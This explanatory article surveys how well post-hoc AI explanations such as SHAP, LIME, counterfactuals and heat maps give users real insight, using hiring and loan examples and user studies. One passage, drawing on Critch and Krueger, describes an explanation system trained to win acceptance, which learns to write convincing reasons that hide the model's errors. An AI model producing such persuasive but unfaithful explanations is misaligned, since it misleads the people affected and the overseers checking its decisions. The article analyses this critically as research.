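# How well do post-hoc explanations give users real transparency into opaque AI decisions?

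## What an after-the-fact explanation is and how its success can be tested

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people. Much of its work concerns post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a decision produced after it is made, without changing the model. A separate program that probes the model may produce the explanation, or the model may produce it itself if it can write. Demand for these explanations comes from the spread of opaque models into hiring, lending, medicine and the courts. A model is opaque to a person who cannot follow its workings by inspecting it. Experiments are the main way to test whether people who receive these explanations learn what the system did, but they measure several different things under the name "transparency".

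### One ranking and three people

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) uses a hiring system as its running example. The system ranks applicants from their CVs and test results. Suppose the employer is a hospital with a vacant nursing post. A hiring manager reads the ranking and decides whom to interview. An applicant called April comes tenth and gets no interview. A nurse on the ward works extra shifts until the post is filled.

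The manager is the operator, the person who sees the output and acts on it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) splits this role between an operator who works the system and an executor who makes the decision, but one manager may well do both. April is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The nurse is a bystander, because the system's actions affect her even though she doesn't use it and didn't apply for anything.

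The manager, April and the nurse want different things from an explanation. The manager needs to know whether to follow the ranking this time. April may be curious, or she may want to challenge the result or do better next year. Tomsett and colleagues see a conflict of interest here, since an organisation may fear that people who understand its system well will game it. The nurse would probably settle for knowing that a machine sorts the applications and that someone checks it. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that treats bystanders and the general public as a separate group from users. Its lowest requirement for them is that an autonomous system should identify itself as one, and higher levels add warnings about the data it collects, but none of this would tell the nurse why the post is still empty.

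Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, includes this dependence on the person in the definition. A system is transparent to someone, as opposed to opaque, to the extent that she can grasp what causes its outcomes. For Vaassen, grasping a cause means knowing what difference changing it would make. If better references would have raised April's chances with everything else in her file unchanged, her references belong in the explanation.

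Opacity has more than one source. The hospital may not disclose that it uses a model or how the model works. April may lack the training to understand an explanation that a statistician would find clear. Or the model may be so complex that its own developers cannot follow it in detail. Post-hoc methods address complexity, but they don't help April if the hospital shows their output only to the manager.

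An explanation can be true and still be of no use to the person who receives it. Vaassen imagines telling a rejected applicant that her file activated one numbered node in a network and inhibited another. This is correct and causal, but she can do nothing with it. Some critics reply that human hiring panels are opaque too, and that nobody asks for the neural details of their members. Vaassen accepts the comparison. People expect coarse reasons from a panel, such as unconvincing references, and a model should supply patterns at a similarly useful level. People need these patterns even when the model is good. In Vaassen's thought experiment, an algorithm called GOV-1 selects government staff better than any panel could, with a right of appeal and full accountability, but nobody can find out which qualifications it favours. A student who hopes for a government job therefore cannot plan her studies.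 She needs the explanation before she applies, and an explanation of a past decision helps her only if the same pattern will hold for the next one.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation because they are simple enough for a person to read how they reach a decision. These models are called inherently interpretable. For example, if the hospital gave two points for a specialist licence and one for each year on a ward, April could add up the points herself. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model and explainability as an active one, involving steps taken to clarify what the model does.

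Calling a model "interpretable" makes a claim that needs to be verified, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that gives weights to the words of a text. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether they reflected what drove the predictions. Even a points list is as opaque to April as a neural network if the hospital doesn't share it.

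When a model is too complex to read, a post-hoc method substitutes something simpler, which omits some details. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that the omitted details may be the ones that mattered, and that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead. Vaassen replies that all explanations of events omit details. This answers the objection only in principle because, as Vaassen grants, someone still has to check whether a given method keeps the right details in a given use.

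Post-hoc explanations come in four common forms. A feature attribution assigns each input a number for its contribution to the decision. An attribution for April might assign plus 0.1 to her test score and minus 0.3 to her years of experience. LIME and SHAP, two well-known methods, estimate such numbers by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes.

A heat map is a feature attribution drawn as colours over an image, a text or a curve. It shows which parts were important to the AI's decision, but the viewer has to work out what about those parts mattered.

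A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the decision to be different. For example, April would have had an interview with one more year of experience on a ward. A program finds the explanation by searching for a small change to the inputs that flips the result, but this doesn't show how the rest of the model works.

Written reasons are explanations in ordinary sentences. They can come from a second program trained on explanations written by people, or from a language model explaining its own answer. They are the easiest form of explanation to read, but a program can learn to write good ones without learning anything about how the decision came about.

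### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that much of the earlier literature had mixed up. Faithfulness, also called correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person.

Suppose the hospital's software drops the right-hand column of two-column CVs, and April's CV has two columns. "Limited experience in intensive care" would strike the manager as a sensible reason for tenth place, so it is plausible, but it is unfaithful. The faithful explanation is "two-column layout", which the manager might well dismiss as a glitch in the explanation tool. She would then lose the one piece of information that could have got April an interview.

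An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and reject those with highlighted punctuation, so they would make better decisions, though the highlights never reflected how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people to judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. The check has to be mechanical, such as erasing the words an explanation marks as important and seeing whether the decision changes. Since any approximation will fail somewhere, they propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which inputs, rather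 than demanding perfection.

Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined explanations as arguments that a conclusion is valid, regardless of how the machine reached it, in a talk recorded in *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025). Such an argument may be enough for checking an answer to a science question, because readers can judge it on its own merits. It does not help April, because a good argument for ranking her tenth would leave the dropped column uncorrected.

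How developers train a system to explain itself therefore matters a lot. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research directions that might lower the risk of AI causing human extinction, argue that explainability should serve "to inform human users, never to appease or convince them". The hospital's supplier might, for example, reward its explanation writer whenever a manager accepts the ranking. If the ranking is sound, an honest account will often earn the reward. But if it rests on half a CV, the sentence about intensive care earns the reward instead. Critch and Krueger call this training to deceive because, over many rounds, it favours text that hides mistakes, even if no one at the supplier intends that.

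The principle allows explanations that people find convincing. As the two-column case shows, a faithful explanation informs nobody if nobody believes it. Critch and Krueger themselves want research on which features of explanations people like, such as simplicity, and on which features improve people's judgement. The harm comes from making persuasion the goal. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes a similar view, treating plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and the pursuit of it as an ethical issue.

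### Tests of what people can do

At the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues document, the philosopher Timo Speith reported nearly 250 properties for evaluating XAI across 160 publications, and Simone Stumpf complained that many studies never involve people. Speith and colleagues suggest treating understanding as a set of abilities that a person can demonstrate, including assessing whether an output is adequate, predicting outputs, intervening to change them and explaining how they come about. Five tests used with people fit this approach.

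One way to test an explanation is to have people predict the AI's decisions. In forward simulation, a person sees a new case with its explanation and says what the AI will decide. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from counterfactual simulation, in which the person studies one decision and its explanation and then predicts the result for an altered input. Someone who does well has some understanding of how the system behaves, but it may not come from the explanation. If the model mostly ranks nurses as any sensible person would, the manager can predict its rankings from her own experience. A similar problem arises when language models stand in for human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that their predictions could agree closely with the tested model's decisions even when they had seen no explanation. Accurate prediction also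 doesn't prove understanding, because a person can reproduce a process without knowing why it works, as *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out.

Researchers can also ask people to state the rule they think the AI follows. Their answers can reveal people who predict the AI's decisions well for the wrong reasons, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports some such cases. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because people may have learned a pattern that they cannot put into words. Researchers also need to know the true rule to mark the answers, and nobody knows it for most real models.

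An error-catching test shows people some wrong outputs and counts how often they reject them. It measures overreliance, the habit of following an AI's advice when it is wrong, so it is directly relevant to safety. But a manager who notices that the model ranked an unlicensed applicant first may still have no idea what it will do next. She used her own expertise to catch the error, and the explanation may not have helped.

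The test closest to the usual purpose of an AI adviser is whether explanations help people make better decisions. It needs at least two comparison groups, people working alone and people who get the AI's advice without explanations. Otherwise, researchers will mistake the benefit of the advice for a benefit of the explanation. The test cannot show that an explanation is faithful, since the imaginary system with the random highlights would pass it.

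In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran a prediction test and a decision test using the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI classified each meal by whether fat made up more than a stated share of its nutrients, and was wrong in a quarter of cases. The explanation either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and most preferred the one that showed similar plates.

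In the second experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Those without an AI got 46% right, those with recommendations alone 68%, and those with explanations 74%. Most now preferred the ingredient lists. Yet when the AI was wrong, people who saw plates still answered correctly 63% of the time, against 48% for people who saw ingredients. The prediction test had not shown that gap, and neither did overall accuracy in the decision test.

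Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI from it, but when making a decision they can skip it and take the advice. A small follow-up was consistent with this interpretation. When 11 people had to think aloud while judging the meals, most again preferred the plates. However, the two comparison groups had only 18 and 19 members, and the tasks differed in more than attention because only participants in the prediction experiment knew the true fat content. The main results did hold when the team repeated both experiments.

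Satisfaction ratings are easier to collect than the results of these tests, and many studies rely on them. They should not count as a test because they measure how plausible an explanation seems to people, and a system trained to convince would score well. People are also poor judges of their own understanding; psychologists have found that they overestimate how well they understand the workings of everyday objects. Ratings are still useful alongside a test of ability, and Stumpf and colleagues recommend collecting both so that researchers can identify people who wrongly think they understand.

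The most telling test for a decision subject is whether she can get a different result. She might do so through recourse, which means taking steps to obtain a different decision in future, or by contesting the present decision, which means showing someone with the power to reverse it that it was wrong. To test recourse, April would follow the advice in her explanation, apply again and see what happens. Success would prove the advice sound, though she may have followed it without understanding it. Failure would be ambiguous, since the hospital may have replaced the model in the meantime, or the advice may have been correct but out of her reach. Programs that search for the smallest change to an application have no good way to determine which changes are small for her. Vaassen notes that one person may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another postcode, and would rather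 offer several routes than one.

Contesting a decision depends even more on things outside the explanation. April has to know that a model took part in the decision, and an appeal can fail because nobody at the hospital has the authority to overrule the ranking. Stumpf and colleagues observe that audits after a failure usually don't include the people affected, often because those people never learned that the system had harmed them. The nurse on the ward receives no output to predict or correct and has no application to resubmit, so any explanation that reaches her will have to come from the hospital or an outside investigator.

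## A refused loan explained by LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual

A correct explanation can still lead its reader to a false conclusion about the model. A lending model small enough to check by hand shows how this happens with SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations.

A hypothetical bank records only whether each applicant has missed a payment and whether they have high debt. Its model gives a default risk of 0.8 to anyone with both problems and 0.2 to everyone else, and the bank refuses loans at a risk of 0.4 or more. Ben has both problems, so the bank turns him down. He doesn't know the rule and has only the explanation the bank sends him.

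### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between Ben's risk and the risk of some reference applicant. SHAP needs a reference because most models cannot run with an input missing. To "remove" Ben's debt, the program has to replace it with someone else's.

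Suppose the reference applicant has neither a missed payment nor high debt, so his risk is 0.2. Ben's is 0.8, and SHAP divides the difference of 0.6 between the two inputs. It starts with the reference applicant and switches his inputs to Ben's values one at a time. If it switches the missed payment first, the risk stays at 0.2, and switching the debt then raises it to 0.8, so the payment gets 0 and the debt gets 0.6. In the opposite order, the debt gets 0 and the payment gets 0.6. SHAP averages the two orders, so each input gets 0.3.

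For n inputs, the Shapley formula does the same averaging over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, and S runs over every group of the other inputs. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have Ben's values and the rest have the reference values. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains the other input, and the weight is 1/2 in both cases. The missed payment therefore gets 1/2 × (0.2 − 0.2) + 1/2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. Twenty inputs would give more than a million groups, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample or use a shortcut for a particular type of model.

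Now suppose the reference applicant already has high debt. His risk is also 0.2, so there is still 0.6 to divide between the two features. Switching his debt to Ben's value changes nothing, and switching the payment adds 0.6 in either order, so the missed payment gets 0.6 and the debt gets 0. Ben and the model are the same as before, and both results are correct. They differ because the first reference applicant had neither problem, while this one has high debt, as Ben does.

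Programmers often average over a sample of applicants instead of choosing a single reference, but then the result depends on the sample. If the sample has equal numbers of the four possible kinds of applicant, the average risk is 0.35 and each of Ben's problems gets 0.225.

Much of SHAP's appeal comes from Lundberg and Lee's proof that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one number per input, only Shapley values have three properties they consider desirable. One is local accuracy: the shares and the reference risk add up exactly to the applicant's risk. None of the three guarantees that an input's share equals the change Ben would see if he fixed that problem and left the other alone.

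### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Copies that resemble the original count more in the fit, and a cap on the number of inputs keeps the formula short. LIME gives the slopes of this formula as its explanation.

Ben's case allows only four copies, because each problem is either present or absent. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula is 0.05, plus 0.3 for a missed payment and 0.3 for high debt. It is off by 0.15 for each of the four applicants. The table compares its results with the model's and with the totals from adding SHAP's shares to the risk of a reference applicant who has neither problem.

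| Applicant | Model's risk | LIME's formula | SHAP's shares added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Missed payment only | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| High debt only | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Both problems (Ben) | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.8 |

The slopes depend on the weights. If each change to Ben's file halves a copy's weight, both slopes rise to 0.4. If the applicant with neither problem gets no weight, they rise to 0.6. The formula then fits the other three applicants perfectly but gives that applicant an impossible risk of −0.4. Lundberg and Lee showed that another choice of weights turns LIME's calculation into SHAP's. Those weights force the formula to be exact for Ben and for the reference applicant, which leaves all the error with the applicants who have one problem.

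Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a linear formula may not be faithful to a model that is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. They suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user. Seeing the fit would help Ben, because an error of 0.15 is large compared with slopes of 0.3.

### The natural misreading

Suppose the bank sends Ben a chart showing his risk of 0.8, the limit of 0.4 and a bar of 0.3 for each problem. He would naturally subtract one bar to see what happens if he pays down his debt. That gives 0.5, which is still too high, so he concludes that he has to fix both problems. But without the high debt his risk would be 0.2, and the bank would approve the loan.

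Ben has mistaken an average, 0.3, for the effect of a change. High debt adds 0.6 to an applicant's risk if they have missed a payment and nothing if they haven't, so it never adds 0.3.

He would have done better with LIME's complete formula. It gives him 0.65, and subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.35, just under the limit. The formula is wrong by 0.15 there too, but by luck the error doesn't cross the limit. A chart that shows only the slopes wouldn't give him the 0.65.

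Ben could not have found the answer by doing the arithmetic more carefully, because the chart doesn't contain it. A stricter bank's model might give 0.8 to anyone with at least one of the problems. Against a reference applicant with neither, SHAP again gives 0.3 to each problem, and LIME with equal weights again gives two slopes of 0.3. Ben would have to fix both problems at the stricter bank but not at the original one, even though the two banks could send him identical charts.

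### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation answers Ben's question directly. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan if they had earned £45,000.

Their program finds such an explanation by searching for an altered applicant x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

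λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises x′ for missing the target score y′, and d measures how far x′ is from the real applicant x. The program raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. Starting the search from different random points can produce several answers. Wachter and colleagues regard this as useful because a person may be unable to act on the nearest one.

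Removing either Ben's missed payment or his high debt alone brings the risk to 0.2. The two changes are equally small, so a bank that sends only one counterfactual has to choose between them. The one about debt is more useful to Ben because he can pay down his debt but can't undo a missed payment.

With more inputs, the answer depends heavily on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They then asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. For a student with an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the program used ordinary squared distance and proposed a grade average of 8.4, far outside the normal range. When they scaled each input by how much it typically varies, the program kept the grade average the same and proposed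 an exam score of 34.9.

For the two black students in the sample, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that a prediction was independent of race, because it describes only one way to change the result.

All three explanations are true if Ben reads each for what it measures. SHAP divides the gap between him and a particular reference applicant. With equal weights, each of LIME's slopes is the average effect of one problem across the four possible applicants. A counterfactual gives a change that is enough for approval, provided the bank keeps the same model. None of them shows whether Ben would default. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that why a system denied someone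 credit is a separate question from why that person is not creditworthy, and that even data scientists have trouble keeping the two apart.

### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods in their jobs. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

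Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. The explanations disagreed more for 1,000 German loan applicants, with twenty inputs each, than for 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven each. This may simply be because twenty inputs can be ranked in more ways than seven. The explanations disagreed at least as much for a neural network as for a simpler statistical model. For photographs, however, LIME and SHAP ranked image regions almost identically.

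In a follow-up, about 25 practitioners saw pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two conflicted. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. They probably had no better option, because the study gave them nothing to check the explanations against.

Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. SHAP gave Ben's debt 0.3 with one reference applicant and 0 with another, and both numbers were right. Agreement doesn't help much. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare a bank's staff some confusion, but in Ben's case SHAP and equally weighted LIME already agree on 0.3 and 0.3, and he still draws the wrong conclusion.

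Explanations can also change when a bank retrains its model on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider a model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, which tend to move together. Because the two inputs carry much of the same information, small random choices during training decide which one the model relies on more. They write that across 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also prove that, with inputs this closely related, no ranking can reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once.

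They propose training 25 or more models and averaging each input's SHAP values across them, reporting a tie where two inputs keep swapping ranks. This is useful to a bank that wants to know which facts matter for predicting default, but less useful to Ben, because one particular model refused him and the average describes many models. The results also concern an input's importance across all applicants, so they don't directly show how often the reasons in an individual refusal letter would change.

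The number of valid explanations matters most when the bank and the applicant want different things. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that whoever provides the explanation can pick the version that suits them without anyone noticing. Ben's bank could remove debt from its explanation by comparing him with someone who has the same debt. A dishonest lender could go further and design a model so that LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking attributions for it, which Slack and colleagues showed was possible in 2020, in work that Krishna and colleagues cite.

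### What attributions cannot reveal

The two banks with identical charts are a small example of a more general problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for the reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's number depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which is often used with neural networks.

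A user of such a method wants to know how the model behaves near a particular applicant, for example whether a little more debt would raise or lower his risk. By the theorem, the attribution alone cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing. If a rule is guaranteed to recognise "raises" at least 70% of the time, its guaranteed rate for recognising "lowers" can be no higher than 30%. Someone who ignored the model and answered "raises" 70% of the time would do equally well.

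The reason is easiest to see with a single input. Suppose a model uses only the amount of debt, gives Ben a risk of 0.5 and gives the reference applicants 0.3 on average. SHAP then assigns debt 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. This number depends only on Ben's risk and the average. The risk could be rising or falling at Ben's level of debt, as long as the model's output elsewhere keeps the average at 0.3. The proof extends this to many inputs by constructing a model that combines any chosen behaviour near the applicant with any chosen attribution.

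The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the input varies continuously around the applicant's value, and some reference data lies outside the range the user is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues say that an input with more than a few separate values would also work. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question with different straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and their attributions do show the right direction. Ben's original model has only yes-or-no inputs, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

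The proof relies on models built to make the explanation methods fail, and ordinary training might never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They tested whether a user could tell from the attributions if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and some other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. All the models were neural networks, so the experiments don't show how SHAP would do on the decision trees that many lenders use.

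Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, more than 90% of the time, whether a small change in any of ten inputs affects a model's output, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. Answering Ben's question takes only one run, but only the bank can run the model.

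### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The bank could have printed its rule instead: "We refuse applicants who have both a missed payment and high debt." This rule is exact, and Ben can use it to work out what to do. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using interpretable models like this one for all high-stakes decisions.

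Rudin first argues that opaque models, usually defended as more accurate, often predict no better than interpretable ones on tables of meaningful facts, such as credit files. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model and explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the contest data, and one she helped build won a prize.

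She also offers a reason to expect such models in many fields. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. Rudin presents this as a theory, and even if such a model exists, finding it can be computationally hard.

Rudin writes that "Explanations must be wrong", because an explanation completely faithful to the model would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which. It may even rely on different facts from the model. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal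 record are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

Rudin doesn't accept counterfactuals as a substitute either, partly because they make it hard to consider facts outside the database. Suppose Ben missed his payment because of a fault in the bank's system. A loan officer who knew the rule would see that the fault had decided the case, but a letter that mentioned only Ben's debt would not show this.

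She proposes a law that would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be.

### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is about explanations that use a second model to imitate the first. A counterfactual doesn't imitate anything, and "without the high debt, your risk would have been 0.2" is true of Ben's bank. The SHAP values were also true. Ben went wrong because the chart left out how the two problems interact, so his case better supports her complaint that explanations lack detail than her complaint that they are false. Vaassen fairly points out that all explanations omit something, but Ben needed the detail that this chart omitted.

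*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that approximations can still give people a working understanding of a system. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and people rely on experts whose stated reasons don't match how they reached their judgements. The paper also cites an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. The comparison with science is weak in one respect, because physicists who ignore friction know that they are doing so and roughly when it will matter. Ben can't tell from his chart that the effects shown as separate bars depend on one another.

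Approximate explanations are easier to defend when the reader can check them. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly sorted 94% of posts outside its training data. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Developers can confirm this by deleting the headers and testing again, so it doesn't matter much if the explanation was only roughly right. Ben could test his explanation only by paying down his debt and applying again.

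Rudin's evidence on accuracy is also strongest for tables of data. For images, she describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical examples, and says they are about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from. She acknowledges that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time to build, and that many organisations lack the staff. These limits give a bank little excuse for using an opaque model, because credit data comes in tables and a wrong refusal harms the applicant.

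The Rashomon set is also a problem for interpretable models. If many models fit the data equally well, a bank that picks a readable one can tell Ben exactly why it refused him. But another equally readable and accurate model might have refused him for a different reason or approved him. Being able to read the bank's model doesn't show Ben that it was the right one to use.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

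Researchers still disagree about how much of the field is worth keeping. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with several dozen signatories from universities and technology companies, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue for moving away from post-hoc explanation of complex models. They judge it mainly by whether it gives users justified trust, and conclude that trying to reform it may only add to the confusion. They want experts to check an AI's predictions systematically against established knowledge and real outcomes, and specialists to study its inner workings. Such checks could show that the bank's model predicts defaults well, but they would not tell Ben what to change.

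Martens and colleagues think explanations can be vital but list seven ways they go wrong, each with an example from credit scoring. An explanation may cite stable employment when the model doesn't use it. A bank may tell a woman that she needed a higher income and a smaller loan, without telling her that the model would have approved her as a man. Sometimes the problem is only a poor choice of format, as when a rejected applicant gets a list of the 100 most important inputs instead of being told that an extra $200 of income would have been enough.

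In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases, beyond what the decision itself already reveals. Whether it does depends on what the reader already knows about the model. SHAP values are uninformative if he knows only that the model is a decision tree, but they become informative if he also knows that the tree is shallow. Counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because the score could change by any amount over a short distance. They become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the score can change.

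This partly supports Rudin, since Günther and colleagues conjecture that explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple. But it also suggests that a bank could keep its model and send guarantees about the model's behaviour along with the explanation. Ben's chart would have been enough if the bank had added one line about how the risk changes when an applicant has only one of the two problems.

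## Two hundred people predict an AI from its explanations

Ben misread a correct chart about a model with only two inputs. Experiments can show whether real readers do better, and how much an explanation's faithfulness matters to them. Earlier experiments compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones, or one explanation method with another. In 2026, Baer and colleagues instead varied faithfulness in measured steps. They asked 200 people to predict an AI's decisions from heat maps of varying accuracy.

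### A hidden peak or valley

Each participant saw a jagged line with no labels on its axes and predicted whether an AI would put it in Class A or Class B. A program had drawn the line as a random walk, in which each of 200 points lies a small random step above or below the last. It had then added either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) to 30 neighbouring points at a random place. Random walks have peaks and valleys of their own, about as large as the added one, so it was hard to tell by eye which one had been added.

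A heat map coloured the part of the curve that had supposedly determined the AI's decision. In the fully correct version, the colour lay over the added bump. For the other groups, Baer and colleagues slid the colour sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the bump. Even in the 55% group, the shift was only about 14 of the curve's 200 points. They also added noise and blurred the colours in every version, so participants couldn't tell from a map's appearance how accurate it was.

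Even a perfect map didn't reveal the answer, because it looked the same over a peak as over a valley. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Their score was the share of these last 20 predictions that matched the AI's answers, so guessing would score about 0.5.

In forward simulation, people can often predict an AI from their own knowledge of the subject. The artificial curves avoid this problem because participants had no experience with Class A and Class B and could learn the difference only from the heat maps and the feedback.

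### Who learned to predict the AI

| Correctness of the heat map | People | Mean accuracy | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues treated a 0.10 loss in accuracy, or two extra mistakes in 20, as large enough to matter. The 70% and 55% groups did clearly worse than the group with perfect maps. The comparison between the 85% group and the perfect-map group was inconclusive. The 85% group's average accuracy was 0.066 lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017.

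Between 70% and 55%, the researchers found no reduction and could rule out one as large as 0.10. They interpret this as evidence of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the map make no difference. But the evidence for a threshold is weak. A group that averages 0.544 can't lose 0.10 without doing worse than guessing. The drop from 100% to 85% was also nearly as large as the 0.081 drop from 85% to 70%. A steady decline that stops once people are guessing would fit the results about as well.

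People with perfect maps fell into two clusters, one with high scores and one near 0.5, which the averages don't show. Of these 51 people, 23 (fewer than half) predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups got more than 15. Less faithful maps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

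After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Only 14 people in the 100% group mentioned local peaks or valleys, and 12 of them had predicted at least 16 curves correctly. Another 11 people reached that score without naming the rule. Nine described something else, such as the line's overall trend, and two reported no pattern. These 11 people may have learned to respond to the shape under the colour without being able to describe it.

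The 85% group contained slightly more people who named the rule, but only eight of those 17 reached 16 correct predictions. Perhaps the other nine knew what to look for, but the map highlighted a spot slightly to one side of it. The marking may also have been generous, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. Across all four groups, 23 people wrote only about the coloured areas, not the line underneath. They may not have understood what a heat map is for.

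### What a simulated AI leaves untested

The experiment involved no actual AI. The class that the program gave each curve stood in for the AI's decision, so the decision was always correct, and an explanation that was right about the AI was also right about the task. With a real model, an explanation can be right about the model but wrong about the task. For example, when the hospital's software drops half of April's CV, the faithful explanation is a bad reason for ranking a nurse tenth. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately, to test whether people notice when a correct explanation reveals faulty reasoning.

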